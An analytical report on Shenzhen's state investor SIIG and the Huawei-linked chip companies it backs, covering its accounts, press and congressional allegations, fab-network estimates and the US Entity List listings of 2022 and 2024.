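# Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group and the Huawei-linked chip companies it backs

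## 2019–2022: Shenzhen creates a state investor for chip projects

Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (SIIG) is an investment company owned entirely by the city of Shenzhen, in southern China, where Huawei has its headquarters. It invests public money in chip companies. In 2021 it set up SiCarrier, which builds machines for chip factories, and Pengxinwei (PXW), which was to run a chip factory. Reporters and analysts have since described both as part of a supply network around Huawei, which makes phones, telecoms equipment and AI processors. A press report copied to the chip-industry forum SemiWiki calls SIIG "a major backer of Huawei-linked chip manufacturers".

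SIIG had only 62 employees at the end of 2022, when it held assets of 38.9 billion yuan (about 5.6 billion US dollars). Its annual reports for 2021 and 2022 cover its holdings and finances, with details on some projects but almost none on the two that later made it known abroad.

### Huawei loses its chip makers

Huawei designs many of its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, but in 2019 it depended on other companies to make them, above all TSMC in Taiwan. A chip factory, or fab, starts with thin discs of silicon called wafers and builds circuits on them layer by layer. One machine deposits a film of material, another prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), another etches away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, and others check the result. Each wafer goes through these steps many times before being cut into chips.

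The companies that build the machines are called tool makers. A modern fab costs billions of dollars, much of it spent on tools, and production stops if the tool for any one step is missing. Inspection also matters. *SZ firm makes impressive debut at semiconductor fair*, a Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission article on SiCarrier, cites industry analysts who say that a slight loss of accuracy in finding defects can affect the yield of a whole wafer, the share of its chips that work.

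In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. TSMC could keep supplying Huawei at first. In May 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to foreign fabs that used American tools to make chips to Huawei's designs, and practically every advanced fab used American tools. In August 2020 it extended the rule again to cover chips designed by other companies, and TSMC's deliveries ended in September. SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, could not easily replace TSMC because it used American tools too. Huawei still had its designers, but it lacked a fab free to work for it and, in the longer run, Chinese tool makers able to equip one.

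Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (SIIG) registered as a company in May 2019, the same month the United States added Huawei to its Entity List. The timing is probably a coincidence, since a city needs more than a few weeks to plan such a company. But SIIG does refer to the conflict with the United States in its 2021 annual report (*2021年度报告*), where it says its Communist Party work aims to break the "chokehold" of America and the West.

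### The city as shareholder

Chinese cities own companies through a State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, or SASAC. Shenzhen SASAC acts as the city's investor under China's company law and its law on state-owned assets, according to its departmental accounts for 2024, *2024年度深圳市人民政府国有资产监督管理委员会部门决算*. It uses budgets, audits and the supervision of property rights to check that the companies preserve and increase the value of the state's investment. It also builds their leadership teams. In a review of its own performance in 2024, *深圳市人民政府国有资产监督管理委员会2024年度部门整体支出绩效自评报告*, the commission describes a shift from managing companies to managing capital, which in practice means leaving more of the running of a business to its managers and concentrating on where the money goes.

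Shenzhen SASAC supervises SIIG directly, owns all of it and selects its auditor. In 2021 the commission appointed SIIG's chairman, Dai Jun, who had earlier headed the commission's general office. SIIG holds shares in project companies, often through a subsidiary. City money can therefore reach a fab as share capital, two or three legal steps away from the city budget, and the fab is a separate company with its own managers and accounts.

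SIIG classes itself as a "functional" state company, meaning one that exists to carry out a policy task. Its registered business in 2021 included finding, studying and investing in major industrial projects that fit the city's strategy, as well as special tasks from the city's party committee and government. By its own account, it exists to carry out government projects, and commercial projects are supposed to make it sustainable. The commercial side was small. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group's *2022年度报告* (2023), the annual report for 2022, lists six funds with nearly 2 billion yuan under management. On the policy side, the 2021 report described plans for a city chip fund of 30 billion yuan.

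### The holdings that SIIG described

SIIG holds many of the stakes through Shenchao Technology, an investment company it received whole and free of charge. Shenzhen had already used Shenchao in 2009 to co-found the display maker China Star with the electronics company TCL. Du Zhiyong, SIIG's investment director, had been a senior manager at both Shenchao and China Star.

Shenchao subscribed 3 billion yuan on the city's behalf to the second phase of the national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund. The finance and industry ministries led the second-phase fund's creation in October 2019. Its registered capital was 204.15 billion yuan, which gave Shenzhen a 1.47 per cent share. SIIG said the investment was meant to draw more of the fund's money to Shenzhen.

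For the same reason, SIIG paid 1.5 billion yuan for 9.69 per cent of Xinxin, a leasing company that the first Big Fund had launched in 2015. Such companies buy expensive equipment and rent it to chip makers, which spares the chip makers a large upfront payment. SIIG reported that Xinxin had opened a regional headquarters in Shenzhen and invested 1.5 billion yuan back into the city.

Its most conventional fab project was with SMIC. In September 2021 SIIG joined a capital increase at SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary, contributing 1.435 billion yuan to a production line for 12-inch wafers. The line was to make chips at 28 nanometres and above, a mature technology, and to reach 40,000 wafers a month.

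SIIG also tried to assemble a complete supply chain for chips made from silicon carbide and gallium nitride, known in China's chip industry as third-generation semiconductors. These materials withstand higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, which suits them to electric cars and power supplies. In April 2021 Shenchao bought all of Founder Microelectronics, a Shenzhen chip maker, from Peking University's Founder Group. SIIG wanted to turn it into the "TSMC" of this field. To supply the raw material, SIIG formed Chongtou Tianke with the silicon carbide producer TanKeBlue and put 45 million yuan into it in 2021. Planned investment totaled roughly 10 billion yuan, in stages. The battery maker CATL joined in 2022 as a partner and main customer.

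### SiCarrier and PXW in the 2021 report

In the chronology of its 2021 report SIIG lists itself as the founder of both companies: PXW in June 2021 and SiCarrier in August.

SIIG describes PXW as a wholly owned subsidiary of Shenchao that would make chips to order for cars, connected devices and mobile terminals in the region around Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Macau. It was to build several production lines and gradually reach a capacity of more than 20,000 wafers by 2025. SIIG did not give the period for that figure. Fabs normally quote capacity per month, and if SIIG did too, PXW would have been about half the size of the SMIC project. SIIG also did not say how advanced the chips would be.

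SIIG wrote far less about SiCarrier. It gave the company's founding date but left it out of the organisation chart, which includes PXW. SiCarrier otherwise appears only in one diagram of the silicon carbide and gallium nitride chain, as the supplier of Chinese-made equipment. In the same diagram, "HiSilicon and other local design forces" handle chip design, Chongtou Tianke handles wafers and Founder Microelectronics handles chip production. SIIG called this arrangement a "virtual IDM". An IDM, or integrated device manufacturer, designs and makes its own chips, while in the virtual version separate companies handle those stages under a common plan.

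So by its own account SIIG was planning, soon after Huawei lost TSMC, around a tool maker that it had just founded and a design house that Huawei owns. That is worth having in writing from the group itself, though it goes only so far. A planning diagram is no evidence of a contract or of shared ownership, and the chips in question were power chips, which are a different business from the phone and AI processors that the American rules had cut off. Huawei's own name is in neither annual report. (Anyone who searches the Chinese text will find a deputy general manager called Lu Huawei.)

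Later company records match the 2021 report on who owned SiCarrier. In an article for the business news site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) listed SIIG as the full owner of both SiCarrier Technology, founded in 2021, and its subsidiary SiCarrier Industrial, founded in 2022. Some accounts, including the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's, date SiCarrier to 2022, probably because there are two companies.

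### Four times the assets in one year

SIIG's balance sheet doubled in 2021 and then quadrupled in 2022. The amounts below are in billions of yuan at the end of each year, except net profit, which covers the whole year. The 2021 figures come from the 2022 report, in which SIIG moved some items to new headings without changing the total.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 4.91 | 9.67 | 38.90 |
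| Other equity instruments | 0.79 (under an older heading) | 5.99 | 23.12 |
| Other receivables | 0.45 | 0.003 | 11.78 |
| Fixed assets | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Construction in progress | none | none | none |
| Other payables | 1.44 | 3.19 | 23.69 |
| Long-term loans | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Paid-in capital | 1.73 | 4.87 | 13.64 |
| Net profit | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.021 |

The money came from two sources. One was the city, which paid in about 8.8 billion yuan of new capital during 2022. By comparison, Shenzhen SASAC's *项目支出绩效自评表*, a self-assessment of spending on strategic industries, records 3 billion yuan of new capital in 2024 for 11 city companies together, including those that run the metro and the airport. At the end of 2022, SIIG's paid-in capital exceeded its registered capital of 7.7 billion yuan, so the city seems to have paid before the paperwork for the capital increases was complete.

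The larger part, 20.5 billion yuan, came in as "other payables", which covers debts outside ordinary trade, such as deposits, advances and sums due to related organisations. SIIG publishes its balance sheet without the notes that would identify the creditors. They are unlikely to be banks or bondholders, because loans and bonds are recorded under other headings. Long-term loans stayed at 0.9 billion yuan, and SIIG had no bonds outstanding, although the Shenzhen Stock Exchange had approved an issue of up to 2 billion yuan. The money could be public funds intended for particular projects, but that is a guess.

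Partway through 2022, SIIG forecast total assets of 32 billion yuan for the end of that year. The actual total was higher because liabilities exceeded the forecast by nearly 7 billion yuan, while equity almost exactly matched it.

Almost all of the new money then left SIIG, 17.1 billion yuan of it as "other equity instruments" and 11.8 billion as "other receivables", which are sums owed to SIIG outside ordinary trade. Little of the rise in equity instruments can have come from revaluation, because SIIG recorded a gain of only 26 million yuan on them in 2022. The stakes with published prices, in the Big Fund, SMIC and Xinxin, account for only 5.9 billion yuan of commitments, most of it from earlier years. SIIG was still paying instalments to the Big Fund in 2022, and it also backed a 12-inch fab of China Resources Microelectronics for an amount it did not publish. Even if the whole Big Fund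 subscription had fallen due in 2022, some 14 billion yuan of new shareholdings would still have no published breakdown.

### Were the fabs inside the group's accounts?

Under Chinese accounting standards, which closely follow the international ones here, the treatment of a stake depends on how much say the investor has. If SIIG controls a company, it must consolidate it, adding the company's buildings, machines, debts and sales to its own line by line, and the shares no longer appear on the group balance sheet. If SIIG has significant influence but not control, the stake belongs under "long-term equity investments". If it has neither and does not intend to trade the shares, they can go under "other equity instruments".

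PXW was formally a wholly owned subsidiary at the time of the 2021 report, so its fab should have appeared in the consolidated accounts as it was built. SIIG wrote that several major production lines were under construction at the end of 2022, but its accounts listed 0.26 billion yuan of fixed assets, no construction in progress and no leased assets. SMIC had put the cost of its Shenzhen line at 2.35 billion dollars, more than 60 times SIIG's total fixed assets.

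The income statement supports the same conclusion. A young tool maker spends heavily on research, but SIIG left the research expenses line blank in both years. Its text did claim that research spending equalled 11.8 per cent, presumably of revenue, which would make it less than 5 million yuan. Founder Microelectronics is perhaps the clearest case, because it was already a working chip maker when Shenchao bought it. Yet group revenue for 2021 was only 15 million yuan, and the cash flow statement has no entry for the purchase of a subsidiary.

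Two parts of SIIG's 2022 report outside the financial statements are also consistent with this. The internal controls review covered head office and every affiliate with actual business, which it listed as Shenchao, the fund manager Chongtou Capital and the biotechnology company Tianzhibao. According to their biographies in the report, SIIG's executives sat on the boards of Xinxin, Chongtou Tianke and SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary. None had a listed post at PXW, SiCarrier or Founder Microelectronics.

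The most likely inference is that SIIG did not treat these companies as subsidiaries under its control, and that some of the unexplained 23.1 billion yuan in equity stakes is money for fabs. Full ownership is not enough to establish control in the accounting sense. The owner must also be able to direct the activities that matter, stand to gain or lose from the results, and be able to use its power to affect those results. An owner that has handed those decisions to someone else by contract, or that holds the shares on behalf of the city, could have grounds to leave a company out of its consolidated accounts. New shareholders might also have diluted Shenchao's stake in PXW during 2022. Dilution is harder to believe for SiCarrier, because later company records show full ownership.

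SIIG was aware of the general problem. In 2022 it conducted a special study of "holding the shares without holding the power", a phrase Chinese state-asset officials use for companies that the state owns but does not run. It did not name the companies concerned. The accounts contain no information about who else, if anyone, was directing them. Claims about whose orders SIIG followed come from other sources, beginning with Bloomberg's reporting in 2023.

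The text of SIIG's 2022 report, issued in June 2023, no longer mentioned SiCarrier or PXW. It still listed SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary, Founder Microelectronics, Xinxin and Chongtou Tianke among the group's successes, and it added China Resources Microelectronics. SIIG gave no reason for the omission. It may have sold or handed over the stakes, although later records make that doubtful for SiCarrier, or it may have preferred not to advertise them after the United States added PXW to the Entity List in December 2022.

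## 2023: Reports tie the investor to Huawei

Two Bloomberg articles made the connection public. The first, in August 2023, was about chip plants that Huawei was supposedly building under other companies' names. The second, in December, was about SIIG itself.

### A trade group's list of plants

Bloomberg's *Huawei Building Secret Network for Chips, Trade Group Warns* (King and Wu, 2023) drew on a presentation that the Semiconductor Industry Association gave its members in April. The association is a Washington lobby group whose members include most of the world's chip makers. It said Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022, had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three others. It also said the central government and the city of Shenzhen were providing about $30 billion.

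The other names would matter because American export rules in 2023 were stricter for Huawei than for most Chinese chipmakers. Controls introduced in October 2022 restricted tools for advanced chips across all of China, but an ordinary Chinese fab could still buy older equipment for chips at 28 nanometres and above. Huawei was on the Entity List, so it needed a licence even for that equipment, and the Commerce Department rarely granted one. A 28-nanometre fab with no visible tie to Huawei could therefore order American machines that Huawei could not, and the supplier might never learn of the connection.

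The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* named the five plants and their products. Two of the companies were already on the Entity List.

| Company | Location | Products | On the Entity List in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensun (PST) | Shenzhen | Logic chips at 28 and 40 nanometres | No |
| PXW | Shenzhen | Image sensors and radio chips | Yes |
| SwaySure | Shenzhen | Memory for cars, consumer electronics and wearables | No |
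| Fujian Jinhua | Fujian province | DRAM, the working memory of computers | Yes |
| Si'En | Qingdao | Microcontrollers and power chips | No |

The three plants in Shenzhen were probably the new ones, and the other two the acquisitions. These were factories for the many ordinary chips that Huawei's products need, and they could not have replaced TSMC. Calling them Huawei's implied that Huawei backed them, which the share register neither confirmed nor ruled out. SIIG had described PXW as wholly owned by its subsidiary Shenchao, and DIGITIMES wrote in 2025 that most companies in the network were state-owned or backed by local governments.

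The Semiconductor Industry Association told Bloomberg that several news outlets had covered these developments months before it "simply highlighted" them at a meeting on market trends. A day later, in its *SIA Statement on Recent News Story* (2023), the association said that it "did not issue any warnings or sound any alarms" and that the story contained several inaccuracies, which it did not list. It also said its summary came from publicly available information.

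The reply is correct that the presentation summarized press coverage, so the presentation can't independently confirm that coverage. In October 2022, Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Seems to Use Chinese Semiconductor Startups to Evade US Sanctions* had relayed a Bloomberg story about PXW. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, said at the time that it knew of the suspicions about PXW and Huawei. Bloomberg could not tell whether PXW was using staff or intellectual property from Huawei's HiSilicon. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* also cited older reports on the Shenzhen companies and described PXW's head as a former Huawei executive.

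The association had no single obvious interest in the matter, because its members' interests differed. They included Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and some of the chip makers stood to face new Chinese competitors. They also included the tool makers Applied Materials and ASML, and tool makers lose Chinese sales whenever the controls tighten. King and Wu suggested that the association may have wanted to warn members about customers with hidden ties. Under the American rules, a supplier must investigate a buyer if it sees a "red flag". The export lawyer Kevin Wolf told them that without one, the supplier has no duty to check what the buyer tells it. A list of suspected Huawei plants helps careful suppliers, but it also makes it harder for a supplier that wants the sale to claim it did not know.

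The Bureau of Industry and Security did not confirm the network. It said it was "no surprise" that Huawei, Fujian Jinhua, PXW and others had sought substantial state support, which leaves open whether they worked together. Huawei did not respond, according to TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023).

### Bloomberg names SIIG

Six days after the August article, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor of its own design. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the chip a legitimate breakthrough and described Huawei as in effect the leader of a state-backed team that included SMIC and two large tool makers, AMEC and Naura. The phone made Huawei's chip supply a political question in Washington, but it is not evidence that SIIG had a part in that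 supply. SMIC made the processor, in Shanghai according to CSIS, while SIIG's stake was in SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary, whose production line was for much older technology.

On 1 December, Bloomberg's *China Secretly Transforms Huawei Into Most Powerful Chip War Weapon* (2023) put SIIG at the centre of a network of companies helping Huawei build its own chip supply. Its reporters used company registers, patent records, a visit to a SiCarrier site and unnamed sources, and the strongest claims rest on the unnamed sources.

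The registry data came from Tianyancha, an online service that compiles Chinese company registrations. According to these records, SIIG had invested in about a dozen companies in the chip supply chain, including three Huawei-linked fabs. The three fabs were almost certainly PXW, Pensun and SwaySure, the Shenzhen plants on the trade association's list. SiCarrier was the largest shareholder in Zetop Technologies, a maker of optical machines. The second largest was the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, an affiliate of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that has some of China's best optics for lithography.

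Zetop works in optics, where Chinese tool makers had the most to catch up on. How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print depends heavily on its light source and lenses. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind, and has never sold one to China. By late 2023 it was also about to stop selling Chinese customers most of its deep ultraviolet machines, the previous generation. A city-owned tool maker that buys into an optics company alongside the Changchun institute is plausibly preparing to build lithography equipment. But a share register doesn't give the reasons for an investment, and "Huawei-linked" was Bloomberg's description, not an entry in the database.

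Patent records tie Huawei to SiCarrier more directly. Bloomberg found in data from the China National Intellectual Property Administration that Huawei had transferred about a dozen patents to SiCarrier. The transfers are strong evidence that the two companies dealt with each other, but much weaker evidence that they shared chip technology. Bloomberg's examples were soundproofing for electronic machines and designs for data centres. The SiCarrier patent that attracted attention in 2023 was the company's own rather than one transferred from Huawei. TrendForce later described it as a method of making 5-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet tools.

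Huawei said that any suggestion of an in-depth partnership with SiCarrier on chip technologies was "inconsistent with the facts". This denial is narrow enough that it could be true even if Huawei had sold a dozen patents on soundproofing and data centres. SIIG, SiCarrier and SiCarrier's affiliates did not respond to Bloomberg.

(Readers who come across the patents elsewhere should check the direction. TrendForce's *Chinese Government Invests in Huawei Supply Chain* (2023), written within days of the Bloomberg article, has SiCarrier transferring them to Huawei, which is backwards.)

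On the site visit, Bloomberg's reporters found a SiCarrier facility on the top floor of a six-storey building in Shenzhen's eastern suburbs. An evacuation map on the wall listed its products as pumps, pressure control valves and parts for laser-driven light sources, all for chipmaking equipment. The reporters described nothing there that pointed to Huawei.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that SIIG had direct orders to support China's chip efforts "and Huawei specifically", and that the decision to put Huawei in charge of the national effort came from the top of the government. They described SiCarrier as a link between Huawei and the rest of the supply chain, dealing mainly with the 2012 Lab, Huawei's internal research arm. One person said SiCarrier was recruiting elite engineers to work directly on Huawei's projects in Shenzhen and nearby Dongguan, and telling them not to reveal whom they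 really worked for.

The orders would suit a company set up to carry out the city's policy tasks, but no published document confirms them. The founding date offers little evidence either. TrendForce wrote that the government "swiftly established" SIIG when the United States blacklisted Huawei on 15 May 2019. *Despite U.S. sanctions, Huawei has come "roaring back"* (2024), an IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, dates the registration to 16 May, too soon for the blacklisting to have caused it. The wider conflict may have prompted it, since, according to CSIS, chip self-sufficiency had become a top national security priority for China after the American measures against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018.

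The claims about staff have better support. The *Journal* reported in July 2024, also citing unnamed people, that two companies set up by SIIG employed former Huawei executives. It said Huawei's personnel managers had asked researchers whether they would move to one of these companies, which had received about a dozen patents, and promised that they could keep their benefits. Bloomberg's patent records suggest that this company was SiCarrier. The two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people, but the offer to keep benefits is specific and would be odd between companies with no close relationship. I am wary of the *Journal*'s other evidence, that Shenzhen's imports of chipmaking tools surged after SIIG's creation. SMIC was equipping its own Shenzhen line in those years, so the surge may have had little to do with Huawei.

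In its broadest denial, Huawei told Bloomberg that the government was not supporting its development of semiconductor technologies, and called the account "entirely speculation and conjecture based on information online". According to the *Journal*, Huawei's financial reports show more than $1 billion in government grants for 2023 and nearly $3 billion over five years, about 3 per cent of its research spending. The denial could therefore be true only of chips, and even there the *Journal*'s sources contradicted it, saying that Huawei was leading a government-funded project to develop memory for AI chips.

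### What the $30 billion could have meant

The association's $30 billion is more than five times SIIG's total assets at the end of 2022 (about $5.6 billion), so SIIG cannot have held most of it.

The two numbers measure different things. SIIG's is a balance on one day, and it includes stakes in SMIC, the national chip fund and other projects with no reported tie to Huawei. The $30 billion was an estimate of state funding for Huawei's move into chip production over an unspecified period. It included money from Beijing as well as Shenzhen, and covered plants in Fujian and Qingdao. Some state help would not appear on an investor's balance sheet. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Bloomberg that Chinese authorities build apartment blocks for chip companies, help them with land and waive their income tax. Shenzhen also has other funding channels. According to Shenzhen Government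 Online, municipal money and private capital had together created 38 chip-related funds by October 2024, with a combined scale of more than 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion).

For five mature fabs alone, $30 billion, or $6 billion each, is high by two comparisons. Five lines like SMIC's in Shenzhen, at $2.35 billion each, would cost less than $12 billion. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Receiving 40 Trillion KRW in Chinese Government Support* cites another of the association's estimates, that China would spend about $100 billion on 23 fabs by 2030, or a little over $4 billion each. However, the association said "at least" five, and a long programme with later expansions could reach $30 billion. That sum is also slightly more than the entire second phase of the national chip fund, which RSIS (2023), a Singapore research school, put at about $27.4 billion for the whole industry.

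The association gave no source for the figure in its statement, and that autumn CSIS still listed the level of subsidy to Huawei among the questions American intelligence needed to answer. The $30 billion is best read as a rough and rather high estimate of what a programme might cost over several years. In December Bloomberg called the programme a "state-sponsored endeavor" to help Huawei build fabs, and said SIIG's network came "in addition". The programme and the network can't simply be added together, because three of the fabs appear in both.

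Many outlets that repeated the claim blurred the timing of the funding. The Reuters version, which Business Recorder carried as *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), said in one sentence that Huawei moved into chip production "last year" and was "receiving an estimated $30 billion". Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions* changed the tense to "has received". eeNews Europe said Huawei received the money to speed its move into chip production in 2022, which reads like funding for a single year. Notebookcheck said nearly the whole sum had already been paid out as subsidies for one modern factory.

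SIIG's total assets across all its activities grew by only about $4 billion in 2022. RSIS put Huawei's state grants from 2020 to 2022 at a total of about $1.6 billion. That figure excludes any money the state put directly into fabs Huawei did not own, including any share capital from SIIG.

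## 2024: Estimates of the fab network and the US blacklisting

At the end of 2023, PXW was the only one of SIIG's Huawei-linked companies on the Entity List. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was considering adding SwaySure, Pensun and Qingdao's Si'En, and perhaps China's leading memory maker, ChangXin (CXMT). Officials were also looking at Pengjin High-Tech, a Shenzhen company, according to the South China Morning Post's copy of the story, *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources also named SiCarrier, and said the worry was that it and Pengjin were acting as proxies to obtain equipment that Huawei could not buy itself.

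Most of the names were already in the trade association's 2023 presentation, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the Commerce Department had further evidence. The department can list a company for what it might do, without proving past wrongdoing. Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, called such listings "easy to implement and justify". A Chinese ministry spokesperson urged the United States "not to take wrong actions", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Warns US Against Possible New Export Controls on Chip Firms* (2024).

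### Congress names SIIG

By October the department had still not listed any of them. On 16 October the leaders of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), Republican chairman John Moolenaar and senior Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to press for action. They complained that long negotiations with allied governments were giving Huawei time to stockpile tools.

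The department had listed PXW because PXW might pass goods on to a company already on the list. The letter said that SIIG controlled PXW, "is understood" to control SwaySure and is "believed" to run Pensun. It argued that SwaySure and Pensun should carry the same risk because of this link to SIIG and their own reported ties to Huawei.

The letter's sources are weaker than its argument. For SwaySure's owner and its links to Huawei, the committee cited a Baidu forum post and a Baidu question-and-answer page titled "Is Shengweixu related to Huawei?" For Pensun, it cited a post on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers. It cited no company register. The letter is still probably right about the investor, since SIIG's 2021 annual report confirms its ownership of PXW, and Bloomberg's registry data linked it to SwaySure and Pensun. There is less evidence for the letter's claims that former Huawei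 executives ran SwaySure and that the two companies did research together.

### SemiAnalysis puts a number on the network

Twelve days later, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimated in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei's fab network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27 per cent more than in 2023. That would make the network the fourth largest buyer in the world. Together with SMIC and CXMT, which the report describes as close partners of Huawei, it would rank second, behind TSMC. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

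The growth rate implies about $5.7 billion for 2023, and the estimate for 2022 is effectively zero. Two years of foreign tools would then have cost about $13 billion, more than twice SIIG's total assets at the end of 2022. If the estimate is roughly right, either SIIG grew very quickly after 2022 or much of the money came from elsewhere.

However, this figure is an estimate made with two months of the year left. Tool makers publish their sales by country but seldom by customer, so estimating the network's share of the China total requires deciding which companies belong to it and how much they bought. Patel and colleagues do not explain how they did this. The amount is at least possible. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* cites a later House investigation that found $38 billion of Chinese purchases from the five leading suppliers in 2024, all of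 them legal. Huawei's network would have accounted for roughly a fifth of that.

I would put less weight on the claim that Huawei "controls" these companies. Patel and colleagues cite Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg and the House letter as support, but these sources are not independent. The House letter relied partly on Bloomberg, which had quoted Patel in 2023. Patel and colleagues also say their chart of the corporate family is incomplete. They describe the network as state-backed without naming SIIG, whereas according to the House letter, SIIG controls PXW and SwaySure. Both claims of control could be right if SIIG holds the shares and Huawei gives the instructions. That would fit the signs in SIIG's accounts that it did not run the fabs, but showing it would take a contract or a record of board appointments, and Patel and colleagues cite neither.

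### What the satellite pictures show

The paper's own analysis of satellite images found that Pengjin, which was not on the Entity List, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which was. The paper describes Pengjin as a gallium nitride chip start-up, while Bloomberg's source said it made chip tools. The images also showed a new Pensun fab next to a listed SMIC plant. An unlisted company could import almost any Western tool, and the paper raises the concern that the tools would then be moved to a listed neighbor.

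No picture shows that happening. Shenzhen also has ordinary reasons to put fabs side by side, because they need the same heavy power supply, very pure water and specialised gases, and the city controls the land. SIIG had also invested in SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary. If the plant next to Pensun belongs to that subsidiary, the two sites share an investor, which makes cooperation easier but also makes their closeness less surprising.

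The best example, which does not involve SIIG, is a pair of SMIC fabs joined by an enclosed overhead track that carries wafers between them. The fabs operate as one for production, but export rules treat them separately, and only one is listed. A tool can therefore process wafers for the listed fab while staying in the unlisted one.

### Why the list falls behind

The Entity List identifies companies by name, so it doesn't cover a new company until officials find out about it and add it. To do so, they need specific facts to support the listing and a majority vote in a committee of several departments. PXW was 18 months old when it went on the list, and SiCarrier was more than three years old. SwaySure and Pensun stayed off the Entity List for more than 15 months after Bloomberg reported on the trade association's list in August 2023.

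A state investor widens this gap. SIIG had the city's money and did not need a quick profit, whereas a private founder has to persuade banks and shareholders to pay for a fab that might lose access to its tools at any moment. If the United States blacklisted one company, the city could put the next project into another. Blacklisting cuts off spare parts and service for machines already delivered, but otherwise has little effect on them.

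A company takes days to register, but a fab takes years to build and is visible from space, so regulators who look have time to catch it before most of its tools arrive. The title *Fab Whack-A-Mole* rather obscures this limit, though Patel and colleagues partly accept it. They call listing fabs one by one ineffective, yet they also want the list updated monthly, with checks on neighboring sites.

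Their main proposal is to treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a tool is used once it is in China. They want allied governments to match American restrictions, and they want tighter controls on tool components. They would also consider requiring a licence for foreign equipment with any American content when it goes to Huawei's network. The general threshold for American content was 25 per cent. They concede that this stricter rule would anger allies, provoke China and give foreign tool makers a reason to design tools without American parts.

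### The tool makers' objection

Equipment companies were lobbying against export controls. According to Patel and colleagues, they argued that the controls cut their sales and therefore their research budgets, while foreign rivals take the business and China gets its tools anyway. Two California Democrats, Representative Lofgren and Senator Padilla, told the Commerce Department that some companies risked a "death spiral".

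SemiAnalysis responds by citing the results of American chip toolmakers. In the two years after the October 2022 controls, they had some of their best revenues ever, and their margins and research spending rose. Applied Materials' finance chief told investors that tools the company could not ship to China would go to customers elsewhere. Lam Research lost its largest Chinese customer and recovered within a year.

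This answers the death-spiral argument but not the whole objection. The paper attributes the higher margins mainly to China and notes that Chinese firms were buying ahead of expected restrictions. The good years therefore came partly from the gaps it recommends closing, and they are weak evidence of how equipment makers would do under tight controls. According to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), China still supplied 36 per cent of Applied Materials' revenue in 2024, and as much as 44 per cent at Japan's Tokyo Electron.

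SemiAnalysis partly agrees with the companies about foreign rivals. It expects Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC to win the market for simpler tools whatever Washington does, but it accepts that restricting only US companies would shift sales of harder-to-make tools to foreign competitors. For example, only Lam and Tokyo Electron make a type of cryogenic etching tool used for advanced flash memory, so a ban on Lam alone would give Tokyo Electron the Chinese market. The companies conclude that the US should show restraint, while SemiAnalysis concludes that the controls should bind US allies too.

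### The listings of 2022 and 2024

*U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that the coming package would be milder than some versions under discussion. Days later, on 2 December 2024, the Commerce Department still added 140 names to its blacklist, including SiCarrier, SwaySure and Pensun. It left out CXMT and Pengjin, although Pengjin was in both Bloomberg's March report and the satellite pictures.

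The table combines that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), with the bureau's earlier rule for PXW, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022). "Presumption of denial" means that officials will normally refuse a licence.

| Company | Listed from | Stated ground | Licence policy | Special rule on foreign-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
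| PXW | 16 December 2022 | Risk of passing goods to an unnamed company on the list | Presumption of denial | Yes, added December 2024 |
| SiCarrier | 2 December 2024 | Significant risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts towards Chinese-made advanced chips | Presumption of denial | No |
| Xinkailai Industrial Machinery (SiCarrier's subsidiary) | 2 December 2024 | Same as SiCarrier | Presumption of denial | No |
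| SwaySure | 2 December 2024 | Same as SiCarrier | Presumption of denial for specified types of chipmaking equipment, case by case for other goods | Yes |
| Pensun | 2 December 2024 | Same as SiCarrier | Same as SwaySure | Yes |

SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary, where SIIG is a minority investor, had been on the list with the rest of the SMIC group since December 2020.

In its 2022 rule, the bureau did not name Huawei as the possible recipient of PXW's goods, though it did name Huawei in its reasons for listing another chip maker, Yangtze Memory. By 2024 it explicitly tied ten companies to Huawei's part in a Chinese government effort to make advanced chips domestically and so modernise the military. To list a company, the bureau needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it might act against American interests, so a listing does not establish that Huawei owns or runs the company.

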